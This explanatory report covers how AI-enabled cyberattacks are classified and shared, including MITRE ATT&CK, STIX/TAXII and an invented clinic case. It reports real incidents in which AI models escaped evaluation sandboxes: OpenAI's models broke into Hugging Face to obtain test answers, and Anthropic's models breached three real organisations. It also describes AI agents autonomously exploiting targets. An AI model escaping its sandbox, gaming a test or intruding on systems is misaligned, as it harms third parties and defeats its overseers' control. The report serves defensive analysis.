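# Shared Taxonomies and Reporting Standards for AI-Enabled Attacks

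## What an AI-enabled attack is and who can see the AI's part in it

An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which the attacker uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system to help prepare or carry it out. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code. Often it is an AI agent, which is an LLM with added software that lets it use other programs and pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Attackers have used such systems to write fraudulent emails, search a target's computers for weaknesses, write malicious programs and, in some cases, run most of a break-in.

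To learn from one another's cases, defenders have to describe them in comparable terms. Since the 1990s, the cybersecurity profession has built catalogues of attackers' methods, machine-readable formats for sharing data, numbering schemes for software flaws, and rules about who must report what. Much of this was designed before LLMs, when designers could assume that the traces of an attack were on machines belonging to the victim or controlled by the attacker. When an attacker rents an AI model, the company that provides it also holds part of the record and may not know that an attack took place.

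Such cases seem to be increasing. In November 2026, three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, wrote that they had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). They pointed to attack software built around AI agents, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The article gives no count of the attacks and no criteria for classifying an attack as AI-assisted.

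### What counts, and what only sounds similar

"Attack" has a fairly settled meaning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000, which defines an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation, so a failed attempt still counts. An incident is an event that caused harm or a security breach, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not.

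An intrusion at a healthcare organisation in Argentina is a plain example of an AI-enabled attack. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described it at a conference in November 2026. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. CyberScoop reports that the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

In an attack on an AI system, the target is an AI model or a product built on one, and the attacker may use no AI at all. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was looking into a report that someone had gained unauthorised access to its Mythos model through a contractor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. If the report was right, the model was the target, whatever tools the intruder used.

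An AI malfunction needs no attacker, because the system does harm that nobody intended. Anthropic found three such cases in July 2026, when it reviewed tests of its models' hacking skills. The company had told Claude to break into fictional targets on a simulated network with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test environment, the models did have internet access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, so "malfunction" here has to cover the instructions and test environment as well as the model.

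Finally, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that put the data Copilot could access at risk. A vulnerability can exist for years without an attack, and an AI system that finds one for the software's maintainers is not carrying out an attack.

Public discussion often groups AI-enabled attacks with other security events. *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Casovan's October 2026 opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, includes flaws that AI agents found in the programming language PHP in its discussion of AI-enabled attacks. It also uses attacks on hospitals in New Mexico and Ohio to introduce a rise in "AI cyber incidents" in healthcare, but doesn't say what AI did in either. AI may have done a great deal, but a reader trying to count AI-enabled attacks couldn't tell from the piece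 whether to include them.

Some events fit two definitions, even when the definitions are careful. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) presents the intruder as the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting, and the company reported the incident to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Someone with only Hugging Face's evidence would classify the incident as an AI-enabled attack by unknown people, while someone with OpenAI's evidence would classify it as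 an AI malfunction.

OpenAI's own description shifted as well. In a later account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company wrote that it had first understood the event primarily as a security issue, and had since come to see models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". (A strict reader could object that with no human attacker there was never an AI-enabled attack at all. That may be right, but Hugging Face had to describe the event in a week when it could not have known.)

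### Sophos's division into use and targeting

*A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the security company Sophos, sets out a working classification that divides AI threats into malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI. It then orders the uses by how much the AI does. In an "AI-generated" attack, a model produces something, such as a fraudulent email, and a person carries out the rest of the attack. In an "AI-augmented" attack, the model is used while the attack is running, as when a malicious program requests its next commands from a hosted model. In an "AI-orchestrated" attack, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps.

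Separating malicious use from malicious targeting is useful because they pose different problems for defenders. Malicious use mostly raises the volume and speed of familiar attacks, so existing detection tools may still catch a lot of it. Malicious targeting depends more on which components and suppliers an organisation trusts. The distinction also matters for statistics. Sophos says a headline figure such as a 300% rise in "AI-related incidents" would be meaningless if the total mixed a phishing email written by GPT with a coding agent that installed a compromised component.

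The boundaries between the scheme's categories are unclear, and the labels seem to fit single actions better than whole attacks. Sophos places one campaign against Mexican government bodies under "AI-generated" and parts of the same campaign under "AI-orchestrated". It also files the hijacking of a company's LLM-powered workflow under malicious use, although the workflow is itself an AI product.

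Government agencies also disagree on the main term. The NCSC officials write of agentic attacks, while the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "SI-enabled", short for "super intelligence"-enabled, to describe much the same activity, including the same attack software. Searching one agency's alerts with the other's vocabulary will therefore find little.

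### Four tools that people confuse

"We need a common standard" can mean at least four different things.

A taxonomy is an agreed set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them. Sophos's scheme is a small one. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, is the best known, and the related ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that such taxonomies help structure incident reports because they indicate which parts of an AI system an attacker can reach. A taxonomy lets two analysts give the same behaviour the same name, but they still have to find out whether the behaviour occurred. If the taxonomy has no category for it, they must put it in one that fits poorly or leave it out.

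"Reporting standard" can mean an exchange format, a machine-readable structure for passing attack data between organisations. STIX is the common one in cybersecurity. A format fixes where in a file details such as the attacker's internet address and the date go, so that the recipient's software can read them without human help. It doesn't ensure that the contents are true or require anyone to send anything.

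It can mean an identifier, a unique label for one particular thing. Software flaws, for example, are identified by CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, and EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711. A CVE number does not show whether anyone has exploited the flaw. Many attacks involve no CVE number because they don't need a software flaw, as when an intruder logs in with a stolen password.

A reporting standard is a rule or specification that sets who reports what, to whom, in what form and by when. The European Union's AI Act contains one for serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A reporting standard can only compel an organisation to hand over what it knows, and the harder problem with AI-enabled attacks is obtaining that knowledge in the first place.

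*A SoK for SoCs* (2026) reports a complaint from a survey about threat data that standardisation is missing "in reporting and formats". For attacks on AI agents, Pustozerova and colleagues found no security reporting standard. They explain that borrowing one is awkward because safety reporting covers harm that an AI system does to outsiders, while security reporting covers harm that malicious outsiders do to a system. In an AI-enabled attack, the AI system may work exactly as its user wishes while another organisation's system is breached, so a form designed for either purpose will capture only about half of the incident.

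### Who sees what

The provider, the company that runs the AI model, holds the prompts (what the user typed), the model's replies, and account data such as sign-up details, payments and times of use. These records, called provider telemetry, are the most direct evidence of what the AI did, and they can reveal attacks that nobody else has noticed. When Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs, it found the three break-ins described above, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not detected them. But Anthropic had full transcripts of those tests and knew their purpose. With an ordinary customer, a provider sees only the part of the work that passes through its service and often has to guess at the rest.

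The victim holds network logs, login records and the messages it received. Hugging Face had an unusually rich set of more than 17,000 recorded events, which it used to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials the intruder had touched. It openly acknowledged that it still could not tell which model had powered the agents, or even whether that was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open one. OpenAI, which had the rest of the record, supplied the answer.

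A victim can sometimes infer that an AI agent was involved in an attack. The FBI lists quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and use of newly discovered credentials as common signs. These signs are useful, but they point to automation as much as to AI, since a well-written conventional script is also fast. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC considers today's agent-driven attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that future tools may be stealthier. In either case, detecting an attack is easier than establishing what ran it.

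Outside investigators (police, government agencies and hired specialists) work from what they can recover, such as malicious files, seized or exposed servers, and the attacker's own tools. This evidence sometimes shows which AI model the attacker used, which the victim can't tell. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free tool, made for authorised security testing, that criminals had adopted. ARTEX contains no model, so each user has to connect one. Analysis of copies under attackers' control showed that Chinese models were the most common choice, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by early November, and the FBI thinks the true total is probably much higher. The sample may not be representative, because attackers who hide their panels may well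 choose different models.

So each party sees one part of the attack and can act only on that part. Ordinarily, nobody sees all three. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists cutting off access to a model as something a provider may need to do, and suggests that the targets of AI-enabled attacks may need guidance on detection, attribution and dealing with the authorities.

Anyone can download and run an open model. If an attacker runs one on their own machines, no provider receives the prompts, so there is no provider telemetry to ask for. If an attacker uses resold access, the provider does have records, but they may lead only to the reseller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that evidence that attackers have adopted AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely allow anyone to say with confidence that AI caused an observed trend. These gaps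 in provider records help explain that finding.

### An invented example: the clinic

Suppose that on 2 March an attacker with an account at a commercial AI provider has an AI agent write a deceptive email to a clerk at a medical clinic. The attacker sends it, and the clerk gives away a password. On 4 March the attacker uses the password to log in and copy 40,000 patient records. The agent writes only the email, and the attacker does the rest by hand. Some weeks later, police recover a server the attacker had rented.

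| Party | What it holds | What it cannot tell from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | The request for the email, the agent's drafts, the account's sign-up and payment details, times of use | Whether anyone sent the email, whether the clerk believed it, whether a breach followed |
| Clinic | The email as it arrived, the login on 4 March, the log of 40,000 records copied | Whether a person or a model wrote the email, whether a person or an agent did the copying |
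| Investigators | The contents of the server: the stolen records and a saved copy of the email | What the attacker asked the agent to do, unless the attacker kept a copy |

In Sophos's terms, this is the AI-generated kind of malicious use of AI. It is also an incident because the records left the clinic. No AI system was attacked or malfunctioned, and the attack has no CVE number because the attacker exploited a person's trust and a working password.

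If the attacker had instead run an open model at home, the provider's row would drop out of the table and the clinic's row would stay the same. The clinic's row would also be the same if the attacker had written the email without AI, so the clinic's complete and honest report would be identical in all three cases.

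## MITRE ATT&amp;CK: a catalogue of attack techniques built from observed intrusions

To compare notes, the clinic, the AI provider and the police need to use the same names for what the attacker did. The usual source of those names is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that gives each method of attack a number, a description and, for most methods, examples from real cases. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs the catalogue. ATT&CK stands for Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge.

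### From a training exercise to a public catalogue

In 2010 MITRE set up the Fort Meade Experiment, a research programme in Maryland in which staff tested ways of detecting intruders on a live part of the company's network. They assumed an intruder had already got in and studied how much of what the intruder did next they could detect. In a 2013 exercise a red team played the attackers, a blue team defended, and a white team observed. The observers noticed that the red team was not behaving like real attackers. When they asked it to change its methods, they had no common terms for explaining what they meant, as ATT&CK's leader, Adam Pennington, recalled in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital for cybersecurity*. The observers then took scenarios from data on real attacks, and the exercise ended with an Excel spreadsheet listing intrusion methods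 under agreed names.

MITRE published the catalogue in May 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics, mostly for corporate Windows networks. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the catalogue's rulebook, describes its later expansion to Mac and Linux computers, phones, cloud services and industrial control systems. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026. Its main part, Enterprise, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October.

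Everyone in the 2013 exercise worked for one organisation and could look at the same sensor data, so they mainly lacked a shared vocabulary. The parties to an AI-enabled attack also lack shared data.

### Tactics, techniques and the records around them

A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as Credential Access, which means getting passwords and other login details. A technique is a general method of reaching that goal. One technique under Credential Access is OS Credential Dumping (T1003), in which the attacker copies login details the operating system has stored. Its sub-techniques cover the places an attacker can copy from, such as the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins.

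A procedure is what one attacker did. Strom and colleagues give the example of APT28, a hacking group, using the Windows scripting tool PowerShell to insert code into the LSASS process and read passwords from its memory. That procedure gets three labels: PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory. A technique can also belong to several tactics, because the same action can serve different goals. Tactics have no fixed order, so a list of an attack's techniques doesn't show the order in which the attacker used them.

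MITRE also keeps records of 178 groups (named attackers), 842 pieces of software (malicious programs, and ordinary tools that attackers misuse) and 57 campaigns (sets of related intrusions over a period). Each record links to the techniques involved and cites the reports that describe them. Strom and colleagues advise against identifying an attacker from techniques alone, since many groups use the same ones.

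### What MITRE admits

MITRE looks for evidence that attackers use a technique, and the rulebook sorts that evidence into four grades. "Reported" means that public sources describe attackers using it. "Reported, non-public" means that private sources do, though the technique itself is publicly known. "Underreported" covers techniques that attackers probably use but whose evidence is too sensitive to circulate. "Unreported" means that no public or private source describes any use, as with a new method that professional testers have published. MITRE can admit techniques in the last two grades at its discretion, so "observed" is a looser standard than the catalogue's reputation suggests. The rulebook's list of fields for a technique entry does not include the grade, so users have to infer it from the examples that the entry cites.

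An entry must also have the right level of detail. Models such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into a few ordered phases, are too broad to help a defender decide what to look for, while databases of individual software flaws are too narrow to show what the attacker was trying to achieve. MITRE aims for a level between the two. In doubtful cases, it asks whether defenders would detect or prevent the new behaviour differently from those already listed.

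Strom and colleagues work through two cases. Process injection, in which an attacker hides code inside a legitimate running program, gets its own entry because many groups use it and its core behaviour is distinctive. SQL injection, in which an attacker sends database commands through a badly secured web page, does not, although it is very common. MITRE treats it as one form of Exploit Public-Facing Application. On this test an AI-written phishing email hardly earns a new entry either, because a mail filter would handle it much like any other. (MITRE has nonetheless added some AI-related techniques, including several in version 20.)

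MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* names public threat intelligence and incident reporting as the main source of ATT&CK's data. Group profiles must cite public references, and MITRE does not accept leaked or classified material as a basis for them. Anyone can therefore check an entry. But the rulebook acknowledges that the "vast majority" of discovered incidents never become public, and there is little reason to think that those that do are typical.

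One resulting bias is that ATT&CK concentrates on advanced, persistent groups, which security companies like to write about. Fewer reports describe such groups attacking Linux and Mac systems, so MITRE accepts more general evidence there. New techniques can also enter the catalogue late. MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, the programme of its 2025 user conference, includes a talk by Stef Rand of the security company Red Canary on a trick that gets users to copy and paste malicious code into their own computers. The first report of its use dates from March 2024, and ATT&CK's entry for it (T1204.004) from March 2025. In another talk, Neal Humphrey of Seraphic Security argued that the catalogue has no proper place for attacks that happen inside a web browser. His company sells browser security, but one would expect such a gap where few people publish incident reports.

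ATT&CK depends even more on publication for AI-enabled attacks. It has an entry for an espionage campaign in which operators used Claude agents against about 30 organisations. In the copy that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes, both references are to Anthropic's own account. This is understandable because Anthropic had the prompts, but if it had not searched its records or had not published its findings, the entry would probably not exist. The catalogue probably under-represents attackers who run open models, since no provider can report on them.

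### The clinic attack in ATT&CK's terms

Coding the clinic example gives the following result.

| What happened | Tactic | Technique | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker obtained the use of an AI agent | Resource Development | Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) | AI provider |
| The attacker rented a server | Resource Development | Acquire Infrastructure (T1583) | Investigators |
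| An email persuaded the clerk to give away a password | Reconnaissance | Phishing for Information (T1598) | Clinic |
| The attacker logged in with the password | Initial Access | Valid Accounts (T1078) | Clinic |
| The attacker gathered 40,000 patient records | Collection | Data from Information Repositories (T1213) | Clinic |
| The records left the clinic | Exfiltration | None, because the route is unknown | Clinic and investigators |

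The last row has no technique because Strom and colleagues tell analysts not to assume one unless the report states it or nothing else could have happened. T1583 and T1213 both have sub-techniques, but the example doesn't specify the kind of server or record store, so the coding stays at the broader level.

The email is harder to code. T1598 is for messages that seek information, while the better-known Phishing (T1566) is for messages that get the attacker into a system. Many analysts would still choose T1566 for an email that steals a password. Others might choose Social Engineering (T1684), a technique introduced in version 19 and listed in Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

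In the first row, T1588.007 shows that the attacker had an AI tool, but not how much of the work the tool did. The same code could apply whether the tool wrote one email or ran the whole break-in.

### How it spread

Anyone can use ATT&CK free of charge, including in commercial products. MITRE publishes the data in the STIX exchange format, and recent releases include a machine-readable list of changes. Outsiders supply much of the content, and MITRE credits them. Contributors to the April 2026 release include staff from banks, security companies and the American and South Korean cybersecurity agencies.

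Organisations can also add their own entries. At the 2025 conference, Jared Quinn of the FBI presented a custom sub-technique for medical image files that carry malicious code. A hospital could use it immediately, but other organisations would need a copy of the definition to recognise the label.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) cites two surveys of ATT&CK adoption. In the first, from 2020, 81% of the enterprises surveyed used ATT&CK. In the second, from 2022, 48% of organisations used it extensively for security operations and another 41% used it to a limited extent. Small organisations may find it harder to use. Pennington told Help Net Security that their security teams repeatedly try to take on the whole catalogue and become overwhelmed.

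Governments and vendors have helped make the use of ATT&CK routine. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises analysts to map raw data to ATT&CK techniques when they write advisories, according to *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam et al., USENIX Security 2024). Detection software vendors attach technique numbers to nearly all their detection rules, which are stored searches for suspicious activity. When a rule triggers an alert, the analyst sees the technique number beside it.

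### What happens to old records when the catalogue changes

MITRE issues a new version about every six months. Pennington says MITRE tried shorter and longer intervals, and that six months suited both the companies that build ATT&CK into products and the users who want information quickly. Each entry has its own version number, which goes up by a whole number when the entry's name or scope changes. MITRE also keeps old copies of the website and lists them in its *Version History*. Most releases cause little trouble, but two have changed the structure that other people's records depend on.

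The first was in 2020. ATT&CK had grown piecemeal, and some techniques were very broad while others described the misuse of a single Windows program, so MITRE introduced sub-techniques. In March, MITRE's *Updates* (2020) announced a trial version that reorganized 266 techniques into 156 techniques and 260 sub-techniques, with about three months for feedback. The final version in July had 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates July 2020* (2020).

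The change affected labels such as Rundll32, a Windows program that attackers use to run malicious code. In the 2018 edition of the rulebook, Strom and colleagues listed it as a separate technique, T1085. After the change, it was a sub-technique of T1218, so anyone comparing a 2019 report with a 2021 report had to translate the older labels. The change also raised the coverage percentage of a product that detected only the misuse of Rundll32, because the product had covered one narrow technique out of 266 and now appeared to cover one broad technique out of 156.

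The second change came with version 19 on 28 April 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describes how MITRE split Defense Evasion, a tactic that covered every way of avoiding detection, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Roughly, Stealth covers hiding from the defences and Defense Impairment covers damaging them, for example by switching off a firewall. The distinction is sensible because a defender can respond to a disabled firewall even without knowing who disabled it.

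If an old record gives only the tactic Defense Evasion, nobody can tell which of the two new tactics applies without going back to the evidence. Stealth has Defense Evasion's old number, TA0005, while Defense Impairment has a new one, TA0112. An analyst who counts TA0005 across 2025 and 2026 could therefore find a sharp fall even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

Technique numbers are safer to rely on than tactic names because they stay the same when names change. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of detection rules, uses them to measure coverage for this reason. They are not entirely safe, though, since ATT&CK version 19 also reorganised the technique Impair Defenses (T1562).

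The amount of work this creates depends on who maintains the records. The volunteers behind Sigma, a large shared collection of detection rules, relabelled theirs in a single update the day after the release. Customers of the security company Elastic have to find and relabel the rules they wrote themselves, and Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* warns that the rule editor no longer offers the old labels. An incident database would face the same task and should at least store the ATT&CK version with every label.

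MITRE makes these decisions alone. In February 2026 it formed an Advisory Council of twelve people, two of them its own staff, to advise on strategy, content and quality standards. Six of the others work for companies that sell security products or threat intelligence, and the rest come from CISA, JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare and Purdue University. MITRE (2026) calls the council independent but says it has no governing authority. A single owner can probably fix a bad category more easily. Users who have to relabel their records get advice on the transition, but they don't vote on the change.

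### Whether two analysts choose the same label

A shared catalogue is useful for comparison only if people apply it in the same way. Virkud and colleagues tested whether they do, using the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, from October 2022. They searched the rules' descriptions for named threats, such as malicious programs, hacking groups or software flaws. They found 191, of which 37 appeared in the rules of at least two products. They then compared the techniques each product had attached to the same threat.

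Agreement between the products was poor. For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products shared a technique, and the labels matched completely for only one threat. Overall, the products agreed on 37 of 296 labels (12.5%). For the nine threats that appeared in all three products, all three agreed on 4 of 141 labels.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement. One vendor may have written rules for a hacking group's emails and another for its malware, in which case different labels would be correct. Virkud and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also looked at rules that detect the same action.

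Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled the behaviour Application Layer Protocol (T1071), under the tactic Command and Control. Splunk labelled it Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), under Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic would think the attacker was controlling a machine remotely, while an analyst using Splunk would think the attacker was stealing data. In another case, one command would trigger rules in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic labelled it Access Token Manipulation, while Splunk gave it two quite different labels.

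The paired rules are better evidence than the totals, although they are examples and don't give a rate. Each label is defensible under the catalogue's own definitions, which also shows that carelessness is not the main cause. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) points to one reason, that closely related techniques often use the same low-level operations. The analyst has to infer the purpose of an operation because the log doesn't record it.

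When Virkud and colleagues took their results to MITRE, one staff member replied that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and that the diversity could even be good. That seems fair for an experienced analyst reading one alert, and the researchers largely agree. Inconsistent labels matter much more to anyone adding up reports from several organisations, because a difference in the totals may only reflect different labelling habits.

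One remedy is to record the procedure alongside the label. At the 2025 conference, Billy Purnell of Lloyds Banking Group argued that technique labels are too coarse and existing procedure descriptions too vague or inconsistent, and he called for a common structure for recording procedures. If the record included the exact nslookup command, a later analyst could at least relabel it.

### Why technique coverage is a poor score

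Coverage is the share of ATT&CK's techniques for which a product has at least one detection rule. Virkud and colleagues used a version of ATT&CK with 191 techniques and found that Splunk's rules covered 100 of them, or 52%, while Carbon Black's covered 55% and Elastic's 48%. A cyber-risk company told the researchers that its customers interpret 90% coverage as "90% secure".

A technique counts as covered once a defender has one detection rule for it, however many ways there are to carry it out. Strom and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to see how a computer connects to its network. A rule that detects ipconfig, the usual Windows command, will miss an attacker who gets the same details from PowerShell.

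A rule can count toward coverage without being useful. When Virkud and colleagues kept only the rules that vendors rated as high-risk or above, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black does not publish risk scores. None of the products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, often for good reasons. For 21 of them, the known detection methods work badly, mostly because they raise too many false alarms. Another 8 take place on systems that don't belong to the target, such as when an attacker reads about the target on social media. A vendor could increase its coverage by writing rules for such techniques anyway, but its customers would be worse off.

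Coverage also gives every technique the same weight. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022) found that only 44 of the 188 techniques then in the catalogue were used by at least 10% of the attackers the catalogue lists. That count shares the catalogue's bias towards published cases, but Brian Donohue of Red Canary used the company's operational data at the 2025 conference to argue that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein question the assumption that an attacker who uses more techniques is more dangerous.

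MITRE does not defend the coverage percentage. The ATT&CK rulebook calls full coverage unrealistic, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has published case studies that argue against relying on the percentage, including one based on 144 Sigma rules. The Center's *Blog Posts* propose measuring how many ways of carrying out a technique a defender can detect, and how reliably. The percentage remains in use because it is easy to calculate and advertise. Virkud and colleagues found 19 security vendors that used ATT&CK in their marketing, 12 of which advertised results from MITRE's product tests.

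### The vendors' retreat from MITRE's tests

In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE tests security products by imitating the behaviour of known attackers and recording how each product responds. It publishes the detailed results without naming a winner, so vendors can pick the figures that suit them.

Participation in the Enterprise evaluation fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, replied that the team makes the test harder every year to push the industry forward, and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". That may explain the drop in 2025, but participation had already fallen by more than a third in 2024.

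CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom, which have all taken part in MITRE's evaluations, have joined PIVOT, a testing programme that the British company SE Labs announced in September 2026. Its testers follow each simulated attack from start to finish and distinguish products that stopped it from products that raised an alert but let the attacker carry on. The analyst firms Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results, which it expects to do in January 2027.

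## STIX and Automated Indicator Sharing: a common format and why sharing fell short

An analyst who has labelled an attack with ATT&CK techniques still has to share the description with others who might face the same attacker. Many security teams do this with emails, PDF reports and blog posts, which the recipient has to read and copy from. STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression) is a format that lets software do that work, and TAXII (Trusted Automated eXchange of Indicator Information) is the protocol that carries STIX data between organisations. The US government helped create both, then used them to run a free national service called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). STIX became widely used, but AIS lost more than two thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2023.

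### From one analyst's finding to another's firewall

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and MITRE began developing STIX in 2012 because suppliers of threat data each used their own structure, and customers had to convert between them. In 2015 DHS licensed STIX and TAXII to OASIS, a non-profit consortium that maintains industry standards, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's 2020 audit, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*.

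Suppose a security company discovers that attackers control infected computers from a particular internet address. An analyst writes a STIX object called an Indicator, which holds a search pattern (any connection to that address) and the date from which the pattern is valid. The company uploads the Indicator to a collection on a TAXII server. A collection is a store of data that the server's owner opens to chosen users. A hospital's software regularly checks the server for new data, downloads the Indicator, and passes the pattern to the hospital's firewall, which blocks the address.

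STIX also has objects for attackers, malicious programs, techniques, campaigns and victims. In version 1, producers wrote these objects in XML, which surrounds every item with tags, and could nest them inside one another. According to *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024), programs had trouble reading the nested files, and two producers could describe the same threat with different structures.

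OASIS standardised version 2 of STIX in 2017. It uses JSON, a lighter text format that programmers find easier to work with. Its objects are mostly separate, each with its own identifier, and relationship objects link them. This structure should suit AI-enabled attacks, because the provider, the victim and the investigators can each issue objects for the part they saw and link them to the others'.

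The change from version 1 to version 2 took years. A TAXII server can't serve both versions, and Jin and colleagues found many suppliers still sending version 1. CISA, the DHS agency that runs AIS, expected to upgrade the service by December 2018, but it had to wait for OASIS to finish version 2.1 and didn't deploy the upgrade until March 2022. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) attributes the patchy adoption of STIX and TAXII to their complexity, and cites a 2023 survey in which 69% of threat-intelligence teams relied on news and media.

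### The clinic attack as linked objects

Suppose also that, in the invented clinic attack, the clinic's log for 4 March shows that the login came from the server that police later recovered. The main STIX 2.1 objects would be the following:

| STIX object | What it holds | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The clinic, with healthcare as its sector | Clinic |
| Threat Actor | The unknown attacker, under a name the sender makes up | Any of the three |
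| Attack Pattern | Phishing for Information, with its ATT&CK number T1598 | Clinic |
| Attack Pattern | Valid Accounts, with its ATT&CK number T1078 | Clinic |
| Infrastructure | The rented server | Investigators |
| Indicator | A pattern that matches connections from the server's address | Clinic or investigators |
| Tool | The AI agent | AI provider |

Relationship objects turn these into an account of the attack. The Threat Actor "targets" the Identity and "uses" both Attack Patterns, the Infrastructure and the Tool. The Indicator "indicates" the Infrastructure. Leaving out the time stamps and shortening the identifiers, the link between attacker and agent looks like this:

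```json
{
  "type": "relationship",
  "relationship_type": "uses",
  "source_ref": "threat-actor--1",
  "target_ref": "tool--1",
  "confidence": 90
}
```

The 40,000 stolen records are harder to represent in STIX. Version 2.1 has an Incident object, but OASIS left it as a placeholder with little beyond a name and a description, so the number would go into free text.

STIX can record some facts about the AI. The Tool object has fields for a name and a version. The sender can also link the phishing Attack Pattern to the Tool to show that the agent had a part in the email, and leave the login unlinked.

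STIX has no standard field for some other facts. An attacker can keep an agent's software and change the model, as users of ARTEX do. A sender could create one Tool object for the software and another for the model, but STIX has no specific relationship to record that one runs on the other. It also has no field for how the attacker reached the model, whether through a paid account, resold access or an open model run on the attacker's own hardware. Like ATT&CK's code for AI tools, the link doesn't show how much of the work the agent did.

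The evidence behind the link is also missing. The "confidence" value of 90 above, on a scale of 0 to 100, could rest on the provider's telemetry or on an investigator's impression that the email read like a chatbot's. A recipient would want to know which, because these are very different grounds for confidence.

STIX allows extensions for such cases. A sender publishes a definition of the additional fields and refers to it in the data, and a recipient whose software doesn't support the extension can still read the rest. This works well when one respected owner maintains the definition. MITRE, for example, built ATT&CK's data model on STIX 2.1, as its *Guiding Principles* explain, and added its own fields. But if five AI companies each published an extension for recording model use, recipients would again have to convert between suppliers' formats.

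Even the standard fields in STIX 2.1 leave room for disagreement about labels and names, so *Building resilience through collaboration* proposes a style guide for them, based on 18 months of threat data.

### MISP and the Traffic Light Protocol

MISP, the main alternative to STIX, is both a format and a free, open-source program for storing and exchanging threat data. Christophe Vandeplas, who worked for the Belgian military, began writing it in 2011 because he and his colleagues were exchanging indicators by email and in PDF files. CIRCL, an incident response centre in Luxembourg, now leads its development and uses it daily.

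A MISP record is simpler than the STIX version of the clinic attack. The clinic would open an "event" and list "attributes" under it, such as the sender's address, the text of the email and the server's address. A setting on each attribute marks whether other people's software should use it for automatic detection. MISP then compares the attributes with those in every other event in the database. If a second clinic has recorded the same server, both see the match.

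STIX is meant to define every kind of object in advance, whereas MISP's developers add attribute types as users ask for them, and any community can write its own set of tags. A group of hospitals could start tagging events as AI-enabled immediately, though they would still have to agree on what the tag means. Organisations can use both formats because MISP can import and export STIX, but details that only one format supports may be lost in conversion.

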